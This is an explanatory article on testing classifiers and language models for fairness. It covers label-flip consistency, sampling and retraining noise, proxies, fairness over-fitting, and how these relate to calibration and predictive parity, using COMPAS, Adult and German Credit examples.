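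The study also includes a small pilot that varied the descriptions of four patients, with one run per version. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions, while rerunning the original description changed 5. The pilot was too small to detect a demographic effect, and the researchers don't claim to have found one. They also accidentally worded one instruction differently in the original runs.

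### AgentFairBench: pairs instead of unanimity

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test hiring, lending and triage decisions. They wrote 48 fictional profiles, paired each with six names that signal race and gender, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models. They also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason first or to imagine a panel debating the case. Most of the noise floors, which estimate random variation, come from only two or three runs of each version.

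Their preference for pairwise flips over unanimity follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model approves every version of a profile with probability π, whatever the name. Two versions disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), but the chance that six versions are not unanimous is

1 − π⁶ − (1 − π)⁶.

With π = 0.1, two runs disagree 18% of the time, and six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. A tester who compared disagreement across six names with a noise floor from pairs of runs would therefore find 2.6 times as much disagreement as the floor, even if the names had no effect. For scores, the range of six averages 2.25 times the difference between two if the noise is normally distributed. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, interpreting a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

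They now compare the range of scores across six names with the range that six runs of the same version would produce. They also shuffle the group labels within each profile to check whether the groups' average scores differ more than they would by chance.

The results cover 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. In the 23 with a noise floor stable enough to use, the median ratio of observed range to noise was 0.88. Only two combinations clearly exceeded the noise, and neither tended to favor the same groups across profiles. After correction for the number of tests, the shuffling test found group differences in four other combinations, all in hiring, although their ranges were no wider than noise would produce. These effects were small but consistent enough to be detected in averages, as the arithmetic above predicts.

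In all four, profiles with names that suggest white men had the lowest average score, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of them, the model advanced 50.0% of these profiles and 64.6% of those with names that suggest Black women. This is limited evidence about how the models treat white men in general. Each group had only five names, so an effect of particular names could look like an effect of the group, and the shuffling test doesn't show which group is unusual.

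### Sensitivity to any change in wording

A language model may also change its answer after an edit simply because the text is different. Yang and colleagues found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 919 medical questions. Rewording one sentence while keeping its meaning changed 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates.

Changing a label also changes the wording, and measuring sampling noise does not separate the two effects. In their experiment with 100 patient cases, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 the edit had more effect than sampling noise, but in 12 of those its effect was indistinguishable from that of a rewording of similar length. The two comparisons use different statistics, so rewording may not account for the whole drop from 14 combinations to 2. Some rewordings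 may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison with rewording too strict.

An effect larger than sampling noise means that the edit changed the model's behaviour, which is enough to fail prediction consistency. The rewording baseline shows whether the model responds to gender more than to other changes of wording, which matters to an engineer looking for the cause. But a patient whose treatment changes when "man" becomes "woman" has much the same complaint even if replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" would have changed it too.

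### Models that change when retrained

For classifiers that give fixed answers, the best-known measurements of random variation come from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They used the **bootstrap**, drawing many random resamples of the training records and training a model on each, then compared the models' predictions for the same held-out people.

All 100 logistic regressions trained on the COMPAS reoffending data predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. A court that used one of these models would be deciding the second case by chance, because the prediction would depend on which records happened to be used for training.

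Cooper and colleagues call the share of pairs of models that agree about a person **self-consistency**. If B₁ models predict reoffending and B₀ do not, out of B in total, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

This measure is one minus the noise floor, calculated from retrained models instead of repeated runs. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all make the same prediction. With 101 random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7, which means that at least 18 or so models predicted differently from the majority in each of those cases. Nearly a quarter of the test cases scored close to 0.5.

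These models are all blind to the group label, so each has perfect prediction consistency when only that label changes, even for the defendant on whom they split evenly. The label test therefore cannot detect this kind of arbitrariness.

One group may still receive more arbitrary predictions than another. Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference in stability by race on COMPAS, but on the Adult income data, predictions were less stable for men than for women. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) also reports that equally good models disagree more often about people in some groups than in others.

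Bootstrap results include the effect of changing the training data, so they may overstate how much outcomes vary when a company retrains on the same records. But changing only the random seed can still make a large difference. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six speech-recognition models whose training differed only in the seed. For Black speakers, the group the models served worst, results varied 2.7 times as widely between models as expected from the interval calculated for a single model.

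### Comparing the label's effect with the spread across models

To see whether a label effect would survive retraining, the tester trains several models by the same method and scores both versions of every record with each one. The signed difference for person i now also depends on the model r:

dᵢᵣ = sᵣ(xᵢ, 1) − sᵣ(xᵢ, 0).

The tester must score the original and altered records with the same model. Suppose 30% of the retrained models approve an applicant as a woman and 40% approve her as a man. If the tester scores the two records with independently chosen models, the decisions differ 46% of the time, and nearly all of that is retraining noise. If the tester uses the same model for both, and every model scores the applicant at least slightly higher as a man, the decision changes in 10% of the models, always from rejection as a woman to approval as a man.

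The tester then looks at the average of dᵢᵣ across the models and how much it varies. Suppose two lenders each train 20 logistic regressions. At the first, the weight on "male" averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so practically every model gives men higher scores. This advantage comes from the training method or its data, so retraining won't remove it. At the second, the weight averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. A typical model there has a weight of about 0.16 in one direction or the other, so its score gaps are nearly as large as the first lender's, but which sex benefits is random. Whichever model the second lender uses will still treat some applicants differently because of their sex.

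A useful yardstick is how often two retrained models disagree about an unchanged record. If they disagree about 6% of applicants and changing the label flips the decision for 2%, retraining affects three times as many people. The label's effect can still be harmful because its flips may all favour men, whereas retraining may help and harm similar numbers of men and women. If all the flips favour men, a lender with 10,000 applicants would approve 200 more of them if their files all said "male" than if they all said "female".

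The number of models limits how precisely the tester can estimate the average effect. If the label's weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 across 20 models, the standard error of its average is about 0.011, and testing more applicants does not reduce it. If the models differ only in their seeds, this standard error leaves out variation from new training data. The tester can include some of that variation by resampling the training records, as Cooper and colleagues did.

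## Published results and what a high score can miss

Several researchers have published flip rates for classifiers that were not trained to ignore the group label. Verma and Rubin (2018) used the German Credit data, as did Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024) in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*. Yurochkin and colleagues used the Adult income data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* covers both Adult and COMPAS. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested classifiers on edited photographs of faces.

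| Data and prediction | Model | Change to the record | Decisions that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, good or bad risk | Logistic regression | Sex | 8.8% | Verma and Rubin |
| German Credit, good or bad risk | Logistic regression | Sex | 6.0% | Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues |
| German Credit, good or bad risk | Logistic regression | Age group | 8.0% | Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues |
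| German Credit, good or bad risk | Logistic regression | Sex and age group | 12.0% | Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues |
| Adult, high income | Logistic regression | Sex, race and an over-40 flag, all reset to one baseline | 8.0% | *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Logistic regression | Race, reset to white | 2.7% | *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* |
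| Adult, high income | Neural network | "Husband" and "wife" | 15.2% | Yurochkin and colleagues |
| Adult, high income | Neural network | Four combinations of gender and race | 13.5% | Yurochkin and colleagues |
| CelebA photographs, blond hair | Image classifier | Sex, by editing the face | 10.3% | Jung and colleagues |
| LFW photographs, smiling | Image classifier | Sex, by editing the face | 18.1% | Jung and colleagues |

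These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each depends on the alteration used and on how many people score near the cutoff. Even the two German Credit results for sex differ by almost three percentage points.

The 8.8% is hard to reconcile with the weights Verma and Rubin report. Changing "married or divorced female" to "married male" or "divorced male" moves the log-odds by at most 0.06 and the score by at most 1.5 percentage points, so nearly 9% of applicants would have to be within 1.5 points of the cutoff. Changing the entry to "single male" moves the log-odds by 0.24 and the score by up to six points, which makes 8.8% more plausible. Verma and Rubin don't specify which male entry they used in the altered records.

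Verma and Rubin also made copies of each applicant that differed only in age. Changing age by 25 years moved the score by 0.30 on average, far more than changing sex could. But they allowed the score to move by up to 0.45 for that age gap, so only 6.7% of applicants had a change that counted as a violation. A lender who thinks age should make no difference would consider the same result a serious failure.

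### Flips and harmful flips

A flip can help or harm the person whose label changes. The 2026 hiring audit separates the two by resetting everyone to what it calls a privileged baseline. It counts a decision as harmful if the model rejects the person as recorded but would advance them at the baseline. On the Adult dataset, where "advance" means predicting an income above $50,000, the flip rate is 8.0%, but only 0.90% of decisions count as harmful.

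The other 7.1% are people the model advanced with their recorded entries but would have rejected with the baseline ones. The model advanced only 12.8% of the 14,653 people in the test, so more than half of its favourable decisions reverse when the three entries change. If the baseline described the best-treated group on every entry, resetting to it would not lower anyone's score in a logistic regression like this one. The likely cause is age, because the audit treats people over forty as the disadvantaged group, but older people in the Adult data tend to earn more, so resetting them to under forty would lower their scores. Because all three entries change together, the 8.0% doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

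On COMPAS, the flip rate is 2.7% and the harmed share is 2.65%. Both figures fit the same 42 people out of 1,584 test records. We should expect this because the audit changed only race, and only from Black to white, so predictions for white defendants could not flip. About 60% of the people in the data are Black, so the 42 are about 4.4% of the Black defendants. A test that also relabelled white defendants as Black would probably find more flips.

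A study of hospital waiting times shows why flips need counting. In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and data from 173,856 visits to an American emergency department to predict which patients would wait at least 30 minutes. They relabelled women as men, Black and Hispanic patients as white, and uninsured patients as insured, then recalculated the model's accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 75% in every case, and the **false negative rate**, the share of long waits that the model failed to predict, stayed at 21%.

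Stable accuracy is a poor substitute for a flip rate, because newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones. The model missed 18% of women's long waits and wrongly predicted a long wait for 33% of the women who were seen quickly. Half of all the women's predictions could in principle change without altering either rate. The true number is probably much smaller, but the published results aren't enough to determine it. Wang and colleagues describe the false negative rates as improved after the relabelling, although their table lists 21% both before and after.

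### The Adult results in full

Yurochkin and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with four methods for making classifiers fairer. These are their averages over ten random divisions of the Adult data, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap, RMS | Race gap, RMS | Gender gap, maximum | Race gap, maximum |
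|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 | 0.089 | 0.216 | 0.105 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 | 0.064 | 0.192 | 0.086 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.078 |
| CoCL | 79.0% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.163 | 0.080 | 0.201 | 0.109 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 0.067 |

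Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy for high earners and its accuracy for lower earners. It suits these data because only a quarter of the people earn $50,000 or more. The gaps measure how much the model's accuracy differs between the two groups, calculated separately for high earners and lower earners. "Maximum" is the larger of those two differences, and "RMS" is their root mean square, a kind of average that gives more weight to the larger one.

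Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a second model, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output. It more than halved the RMS gender gap, but changing "husband" to "wife" altered more of the debiased classifier's decisions than the baseline's. A model can even out results by using gender to offset the effect of other entries, but its output then changes when the gender entry does. SenSR, the method that Yurochkin and colleagues designed to keep predictions stable, improved measures of both group gaps and consistency on these data.

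Projection gets a perfect score for gender and race, but it can still treat men and women differently. Before training, it removes from each record the gender entry, the race entry and one weighted combination of the other entries that helps to predict gender. The trained network therefore receives the same input for all four copies of a person and has to return the same answer. But the "husband" and "wife" entries still affect the network, and swapping them changes 13.2% of decisions, compared with 15.2% for the baseline. The RMS gender gap falls by only about a fifth.

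### Blind models and proxies

A blind model passes a label-only test automatically. This is the test's chief weakness, because proxies may carry much of the same information.

Suppose a town has 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of each group have high incomes. At every income level, nine in ten members of A live in the north of the town and nine in ten members of B live in the south. The lender's old model approves everyone with a high income, but approves people with low incomes only if they belong to A. The lender then deletes the group label and trains a new model, which approves people with low incomes only if they have a northern postcode.

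| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Prediction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group label | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the postcode instead | 95% | 55% | 100% |

Prediction consistency has doubled, but only 100 of the 2,000 applicants get a different decision. Fifty low-income members of A who live in the south lose approval, and fifty low-income members of B who live in the north gain it. The test gives a perfect result whether the postcode has a real connection with repayment, perhaps through local unemployment, or matters only because it reveals the group.

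A model trained without gender gives identical answers to both copies of a person, however heavily it relies on proxies, because the copies differ only in gender, which the model doesn't receive. Verma and Rubin retrained their German Credit model without the entries for gender and ran the test again. No predictions changed, and they wrongly took this as evidence that no other entry was acting as a proxy for gender. To look for proxies, a tester has to find out which other inputs predict gender and how much the model's scores depend on them.

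The hiring audit suggests how much disparity can come from inputs other than the group label. On Adult, the model advanced women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Replacing every flipped decision with its baseline version raised that ratio to 44.9%, still well below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. On COMPAS, the ratio for race rose from 64.5% to 70.3%. The audit attributes the remaining disparity to inputs such as education and working hours, which it had classed as merit but which differ between the groups. The improvement on Adult came mostly from turning approvals into rejections. The flip counts imply that the correction would have cut the share of people advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

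The emergency-department model shows a similar pattern. It missed 15% of Hispanic patients' long waits and 24% of white patients'. Relabelling Hispanic patients as white barely changed the model's overall results, but relabelled patients who spoke Spanish still had "Spanish" in the language field. Waits were long in 56% of Spanish speakers' visits and 47% of English speakers'. Some of the difference in errors may reflect how often each group has long waits, so it doesn't prove that language acts as a proxy, but the relabelling can't rule out a proxy either.

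In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) avoid implausible altered records by matching each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the same outcome and the most similar finances. They don't match on postcode, so the two people may live in very different places, and a model that relies on postcode can treat them differently. With an ordinary neural network on German Credit, at least 24% of people got a different decision from their match. That is much higher than the flip rates in the first table, partly because matched people also differ in legitimate ways.

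Popoola and Sheppard also ask whether the model reached its decisions for a person and their match for the same reasons. They use **integrated gradients**, a method that divides a score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. A model might approve a man mainly for his credit score and a woman mainly for her years in work, and comparing only the decisions would not reveal the difference. By this measure, about 68% of people in German Credit got the same decision as their match but for different reasons. The figure was around 90% with three methods that aim to equalise error rates between groups.

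Those percentages probably overstate the unequal treatment. If two people have different incomes and savings, those features will contribute differently to their scores even when the model applies the same formula to everyone. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this and argue that closer matches reduce the problem. The share of people with "different reasoning" also depends on how large a difference the tester ignores.

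### Giving nearly everyone the same answer

A lending model that refuses everybody has a flip rate of zero. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes that treating everyone equally always satisfies individual fairness, although the loss may be high. A lender would notice a model that refused everybody, but a model that approves few applicants also has a low flip rate, because it refuses most people under either group label.

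Suppose a model gives a positive decision to a share r of people under their recorded labels and a share r′ under the altered ones. Every flip involves a positive decision under one label or the other, so the flip rate can't exceed r + r′. If a bank's fraud model flags 1% of customers under the recorded labels and 1% under the altered ones, prediction consistency can't fall below 98%, even if the model flags an entirely different set of people after the change. For rare decisions, comparing the number of flips with the number of positive decisions is more informative.

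Measures that compare similar people may have a related problem. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) reports consistency close to 1 on the Adult dataset with one such measure, and suggests that the score may be high because the dataset has few high earners.

Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues found that high prediction consistency can be misleading in an experiment on German Credit. They compared plain logistic regression with two versions trained for individual fairness, IFDA and IFRT. Both add a penalty that pulls the scores of similar people together. The table gives averages over five rounds of training and testing:

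| Model | Consistency, sex | Consistency, age | Consistency, sex and age | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.518 | 0.130 |
| IFDA | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.763 | 0.047 |
| IFRT | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.743 | 0.053 |

Logistic regression with no fairness training has a prediction consistency of 0.94 when sex is changed. The two fairness-trained models score about two percentage points higher, but they miss around three quarters of the positive cases, while logistic regression misses about half. All three rank applicants about equally well, so the fairness penalty seems to have narrowed the range of predicted scores, leaving fewer above the cutoff. A lender could lower the cutoff to recover the missed cases, but the consistency figures would no longer apply.

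The paper defines a positive case as an applicant who should get credit, but the error rates make more sense if a positive case is a bad risk. Under the paper's definition, logistic regression would classify only 60% of the applicants correctly. A lender could get 70% right by approving everyone, because the data contain 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. If a positive case is a bad risk, the model classifies 75% correctly.

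On that second reading, logistic regression makes about 236 positive predictions per 1,000 applicants, and changing the sex label flips 60 decisions. IFDA makes about 104 positive predictions and has 42 flips. Per 100 positive predictions, logistic regression has 25 flips, IFRT has 32, and IFDA has 40. By this measure, the fairness-trained models are less consistent than plain logistic regression. The order is the same if "positive" means a good risk.

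The improvements in consistency are also small. Each round tested 200 people, so the difference between 0.940 and 0.958 is fewer than four people per round. For sex, IFRT differs statistically significantly from logistic regression (p = 0.037), but IFDA does not (p = 0.107). The experiment covers one dataset of 1,000 records. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues wanted to include others, but the methods compare every pair of people, and their computer ran out of memory on a dataset of about 30,000.

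Their proposed alternative has the same weakness as prediction consistency. It takes pairs of similar people who had different outcomes and counts how often the model gives both the same prediction, then subtracts the count for a model trained without the penalty. A model that gives everyone the same prediction gets the highest possible count. In the experiment, they also set the similarity threshold so loosely that every pair of applicants counted as similar.

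Popoola and Sheppard trained a model for consistent reasoning. On German Credit, its approval rates for men and women differ by only 0.9 percentage points. Its F1 score, which combines the share of good risks that the model approves with the share of its approvals that are correct, is 0.815. A lender who approved every applicant would score 0.824 with no gap between men and women. The published averages are close to what a model that approves nearly everyone would produce, though they don't show that this model does so. Its approval rate would help settle the question.

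### Learning only the altered examples

A model can also become consistent for the changes its developers had in mind but remain sensitive to closely related ones. Yurochkin and colleagues found this in a classifier that rates words as positive or negative. With ordinary training, the average log-odds of "positive" were 7.0 higher for names typical of white Americans than for names typical of African-Americans, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1,100. They trained one version of SenSR with the 94 names used in the test and another with a separate list of popular baby names in New York.

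The version trained on the test names had a race gap of 0.11 on those names, compared with 0.30 for the version trained on baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues then compared a sentence about going out for Italian food with one about going out for Mexican food. The gap was 1.11 for the version trained on the test names and 0.23 for the other. They call this fairness over-fitting. A tester can guard against it by keeping some names or words out of training.

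Jung and colleagues found a more damaging case in photographs. They used an image-editing program to change the apparent sex of faces in two standard collections, CelebA and LFW. Human reviewers rejected most of the edited images and kept 230 for CelebA and 144 for LFW. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. **Paired training** penalises the classifier for representing the original photograph and its edited copy differently.

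| Training method | CelebA flip rate | CelebA group gap | LFW flip rate | LFW group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Edited photographs added | 4.65% | 44.71 | 12.15% | 7.86 |
| Paired | 2.53% | 51.01 | 9.20% | 8.74 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 4.44% | 13.23 | 7.94% | 1.88 |

The group gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier gives a particular answer for men and for women with the same true hair colour or expression. Paired training cut the CelebA flip rate by three quarters but widened the group gap by about four points. The flip rate comes from only 230 photographs, so flips fell from about 24 to 6. The same pattern appeared on LFW, which makes it less likely to be due to chance, although the gap there widened by only about one point. Yurochkin and Sun's method, SenSeI, also reduced flips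 and widened the gap on both collections.

Jung and colleagues attribute the result to hair length. Their editing changes features such as facial hair, the jawline and the hairline, but it is meant to leave hair length alone because being male or female doesn't cause anyone's hair to be short or long. But hair length and sex are correlated in the photographs, so a classifier that learns to ignore the jawline can still use long hair as a clue. Comparing the original with the edited copy won't reveal this because both have the same hair length.

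They also prove a limit on how large the resulting gap can be. If a classifier never changes its answer when someone edits the sex of a face, its group gap can't exceed the largest effect hair length has on its answers, averaged over the other features that matter for the task. So a consistent classifier that ignores hair length would have no group gap, if hair length is the only feature of this kind.

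To test the explanation, they edited hair length in the CelebA photographs. This changed 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 20.4% of the answers from the classifier trained on pairs, which showed that paired training had increased reliance on hair. They suspect that when a model can no longer use one easy clue, it relies more on another. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, trains a new classifier to imitate the ordinary one's average response to each pair, because the ordinary classifier relies less on hair. Changing hair length altered only 10.9% of the new classifier's answers, and the group gap fell to 13 points.

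An experiment by Jung and colleagues with artificial marks on pictures supports the same account. They used one kind of visual distortion in place of sex and another in place of hair length, so they could control how often the two occurred together. When the two matched in 80% of pictures, paired training cut the flip rate from 17.9% to 2.1% but raised the group gap from 27.5 to 33.2 points. Hair length plays the same role in the photographs as postcode does in the loan example. A tester could edit hair length along with the face, but would first have to decide that it should change with sex.

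## How the test relates to test fairness and predictive parity

Prediction consistency does not use outcomes. Many disputes about fairness between groups are about outcomes, especially whether the same score means the same risk in every group. The best known concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right in both groups.

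Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both claims can be true, and defines the criteria behind them. Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, let S be the score, and let A be the person's group. A score has **test fairness** if, for every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a′).

COMPAS comes close to test fairness by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

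**Calibration within groups** is a stronger condition from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The outcome rate must also equal the score itself:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

A rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a calibrated score, because it isn't a probability. But a developer can convert test-fair scores into calibrated ones by replacing each score with the outcome rate among the people who received that score. Test fairness doesn't require scores to rise with risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk, which is test-fair although the riskiest people get the lowest scores.

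**Predictive parity** concerns decisions. With a cutoff c, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S ≥ c, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ c, A = a′).

Each side of this equation is a **positive predictive value** (PPV), the share of a group's positive decisions that are correct.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) uses "test fairness" for the condition that a later version of the paper calls calibration. Others call it sufficiency. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls it predictive parity, although the condition applies to every score, not only to those above a cutoff. Readers therefore have to check the formula behind a claim about predictive parity.

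### Comparing outcomes and comparing versions of a record

All three criteria compare different people, and they all need outcomes. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use the name "oblivious" for such criteria, because they use only the group, the prediction and the outcome, and ignore how the model arrived at the prediction. ProPublica could apply criteria of this kind because its journalists had scores, races and later arrests for thousands of defendants. They had neither the model nor its exact inputs, so they couldn't have changed a defendant's race and run COMPAS again. An auditor who examines a lender's new model before its launch can change an applicant's group and rerun the model, but can't check the three criteria because there are no repayment records yet.

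Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) point out in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that a lender can check predictive parity using only the borrowers it approved. It can't check test fairness for scores below the cutoff, because it never observes whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the positive decision is to detain someone, predictive parity is also hard to check, because a detained defendant has little opportunity to reoffend.

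Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. The Broward data record arrests, but the aim is to predict crimes. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a score can look test-fair when it isn't. Computing the score gap doesn't require these records, but a model trained on them will reproduce their errors under both labels.

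Models that give identical results on every real person can still differ in prediction consistency. Suppose all of group A lives in the north and all of group B in the south, and the lender described earlier replaces the group label with a postcode. The old and new models then treat every applicant identically, so we couldn't distinguish them using any amount of data on groups, results and outcomes. We can distinguish them by changing the label, because only the old model responds to it.

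### When one score can pass both tests

There is nevertheless a link between the two kinds of test, through the **true risk**

r(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | x, a),

which is the outcome rate among people in group a whose other entries are x. Suppose a model gives everyone their true risk as a score. Take all the members of group a who score s. Their entries may differ, but people with each combination of entries have an outcome rate of s, so the rate for all of them together is also s:

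P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = E[r(X, a) | r(X, a) = s, A = a] = s.

The true risk is therefore always calibrated within groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) states this as a proposition.

The true risk r(x, a) is insensitive to the group label only if r(x, a) = r(x, a′) for every x, meaning that the group adds no information about the outcome once we know x. A model that doesn't use the group label can then learn the true risk, and that score satisfies both prediction consistency and test fairness.

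Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that people with the same entries have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. They argue that the assumption loses no generality, because the entries can be so detailed that nobody in one group matches anybody in the other. That argument is enough for their theorem, which concerns only real people, but it doesn't help someone testing prediction consistency, because changing the group label would then create records unlike any in the data.

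Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a developer can safely drop a protected attribute if it adds no predictive power. They also note the odd consequence that, if race and sex add nothing, a developer with enough data could train an accurate model on white men alone and use it for everyone.

If the group does add information, the best blind score is the outcome rate among everyone with entries x. This is a weighted average of the groups' true risks,

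u(x) = Σₐ P(A = a | x) r(x, a).

When the groups' risks differ, this average is too high for one group and too low for another. People with the same blind score then generally have outcome rates that differ by group, so the score does not satisfy test fairness.

There are exceptions because the errors can cancel. Suppose a prior record raises the risk of reoffending from 20% to 40% in one group but lowers it from 40% to 20% in another group of the same size, and half the people in each group have a record. The blind score is 0.30 for everyone, and 30% of each group reoffend. This score is calibrated within groups and insensitive to the label, but it can't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

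How much a person's group adds to a prediction depends on the attribute and the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model on the Broward defendants without race and found that adding race did not improve its ranking of them. Sex did matter, because women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score.

Researchers also disagree about how often blind scores come close to test fairness. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training on the Adult and Broward data produced scores fairly close to calibrated within groups, even for attributes the model didn't receive. Hsu and colleagues compared nearly 400 combinations of model and method on ten datasets and found that test fairness was hard to achieve without group data. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measure error. Liu and colleagues average it over everyone, while Hsu and colleagues report it for the group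 with the largest error, which may be too small to affect an average much.

### A worked example

Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a prior record for half of each. The table gives the share who reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No prior record | 20% | 40% |
| Prior record | 40% | 60% |

A court rates defendants high risk if their score is at least 0.4. It could use a label-using model, which gives each defendant's true risk, or a blind model, which bases scores only on whether a defendant has a record. In a third model, a programmer has swapped the two group labels by mistake.

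| Model | Scores in A, without and with a record | Scores in B, without and with a record | Score gap | Reoffending at the same score, A and B | PPV, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-using | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | At 0.40: 40% and 40% | 40% and 50% |
| Blind | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0 | At 0.30: 20% and 40%; at 0.50: 40% and 60% | 40% and 60% |
| Swapped labels | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | At 0.40: 20% and 60% | 30% and 60% |

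The label-using model is test-fair because the only score that occurs in both groups is 0.40, and 40% of the people with that score reoffend in each group. But changing the label moves every defendant's score by 0.20 and changes the decision for the 1,000 of 2,000 defendants who have no record. The model also fails predictive parity. In group A, it rates only the 500 people with a record high risk, and 200 of them (40%) reoffend. In group B, it rates all 1,000 people high risk, and 500 of them (50%) reoffend.

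The blind model has no score gap and no flips, but it fails test fairness. Its scores are 10 percentage points too high for everyone in group A and 10 points too low for everyone in group B. Its PPV also differs more between the groups than the label-using model's does, by 20 points instead of 10.

A member of group B with no record can object to the label-using model because the court would have rated a member of group A with the same file low risk. A member of group A with a record can object to the blind model because it gives them a score of 0.50 when only 40% of such people reoffend. No score based on these two entries can remove both objections, because the data include a difference in risk between the groups.

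This population also shows how large the failure of test fairness can be. For squared error, Liu and colleagues prove that the average distance between people's scores and the outcome rate among members of their group with the same score cannot exceed

4√(L − L\*),

where L is the model's expected squared error and L\* is the error of the true risk. The blind score is 0.10 away from the true risk for everyone, so L − L\* is 0.01 and the limit is 0.40. The actual distance is 0.10. A blind model that predicts almost as well as the best label-using model must therefore be nearly calibrated within groups, but the guarantee is loose.

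The model with swapped labels fails all three tests. The blind model passes all three if the reoffending rates are instead 30% without a record and 50% with one, in both groups. Once we know someone's record, knowing their group then adds nothing about their risk, so the blind scores of 0.30 and 0.50 are the true risks. Changing the label doesn't change the score, the scores are test-fair, and half of those rated high risk reoffend in each group. This stays true even if 80% of group B have a record but only 50% of group A do.

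#### Discrimination that test fairness misses

A score can be calibrated without using all the available information. Liu and colleagues point out that a score is calibrated within groups if it gives every member of a group that group's average outcome rate. In the original example, everyone in group A would score 0.30 and everyone in group B would score 0.50, whatever their records.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how an official could discriminate using calibrated risk scores. In their example, the official wants to release every white defendant, and announces that anyone of either race with a score above 30% will be detained. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to divide black defendants into those with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. These scores are calibrated within each group, but the official detains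 only black defendants. Changing the label exposes the scheme, because a black defendant with a score of 40% would have scored 20% and gone free as a white defendant with the same arrests.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar scheme that the label test would not expose. A bank wants to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas, so it scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. Changing an applicant's group label doesn't change these scores, and they are also test-fair if both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood. To uncover the scheme, an auditor would have to ask why the bank left out income.

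### Why test fairness does not guarantee predictive parity

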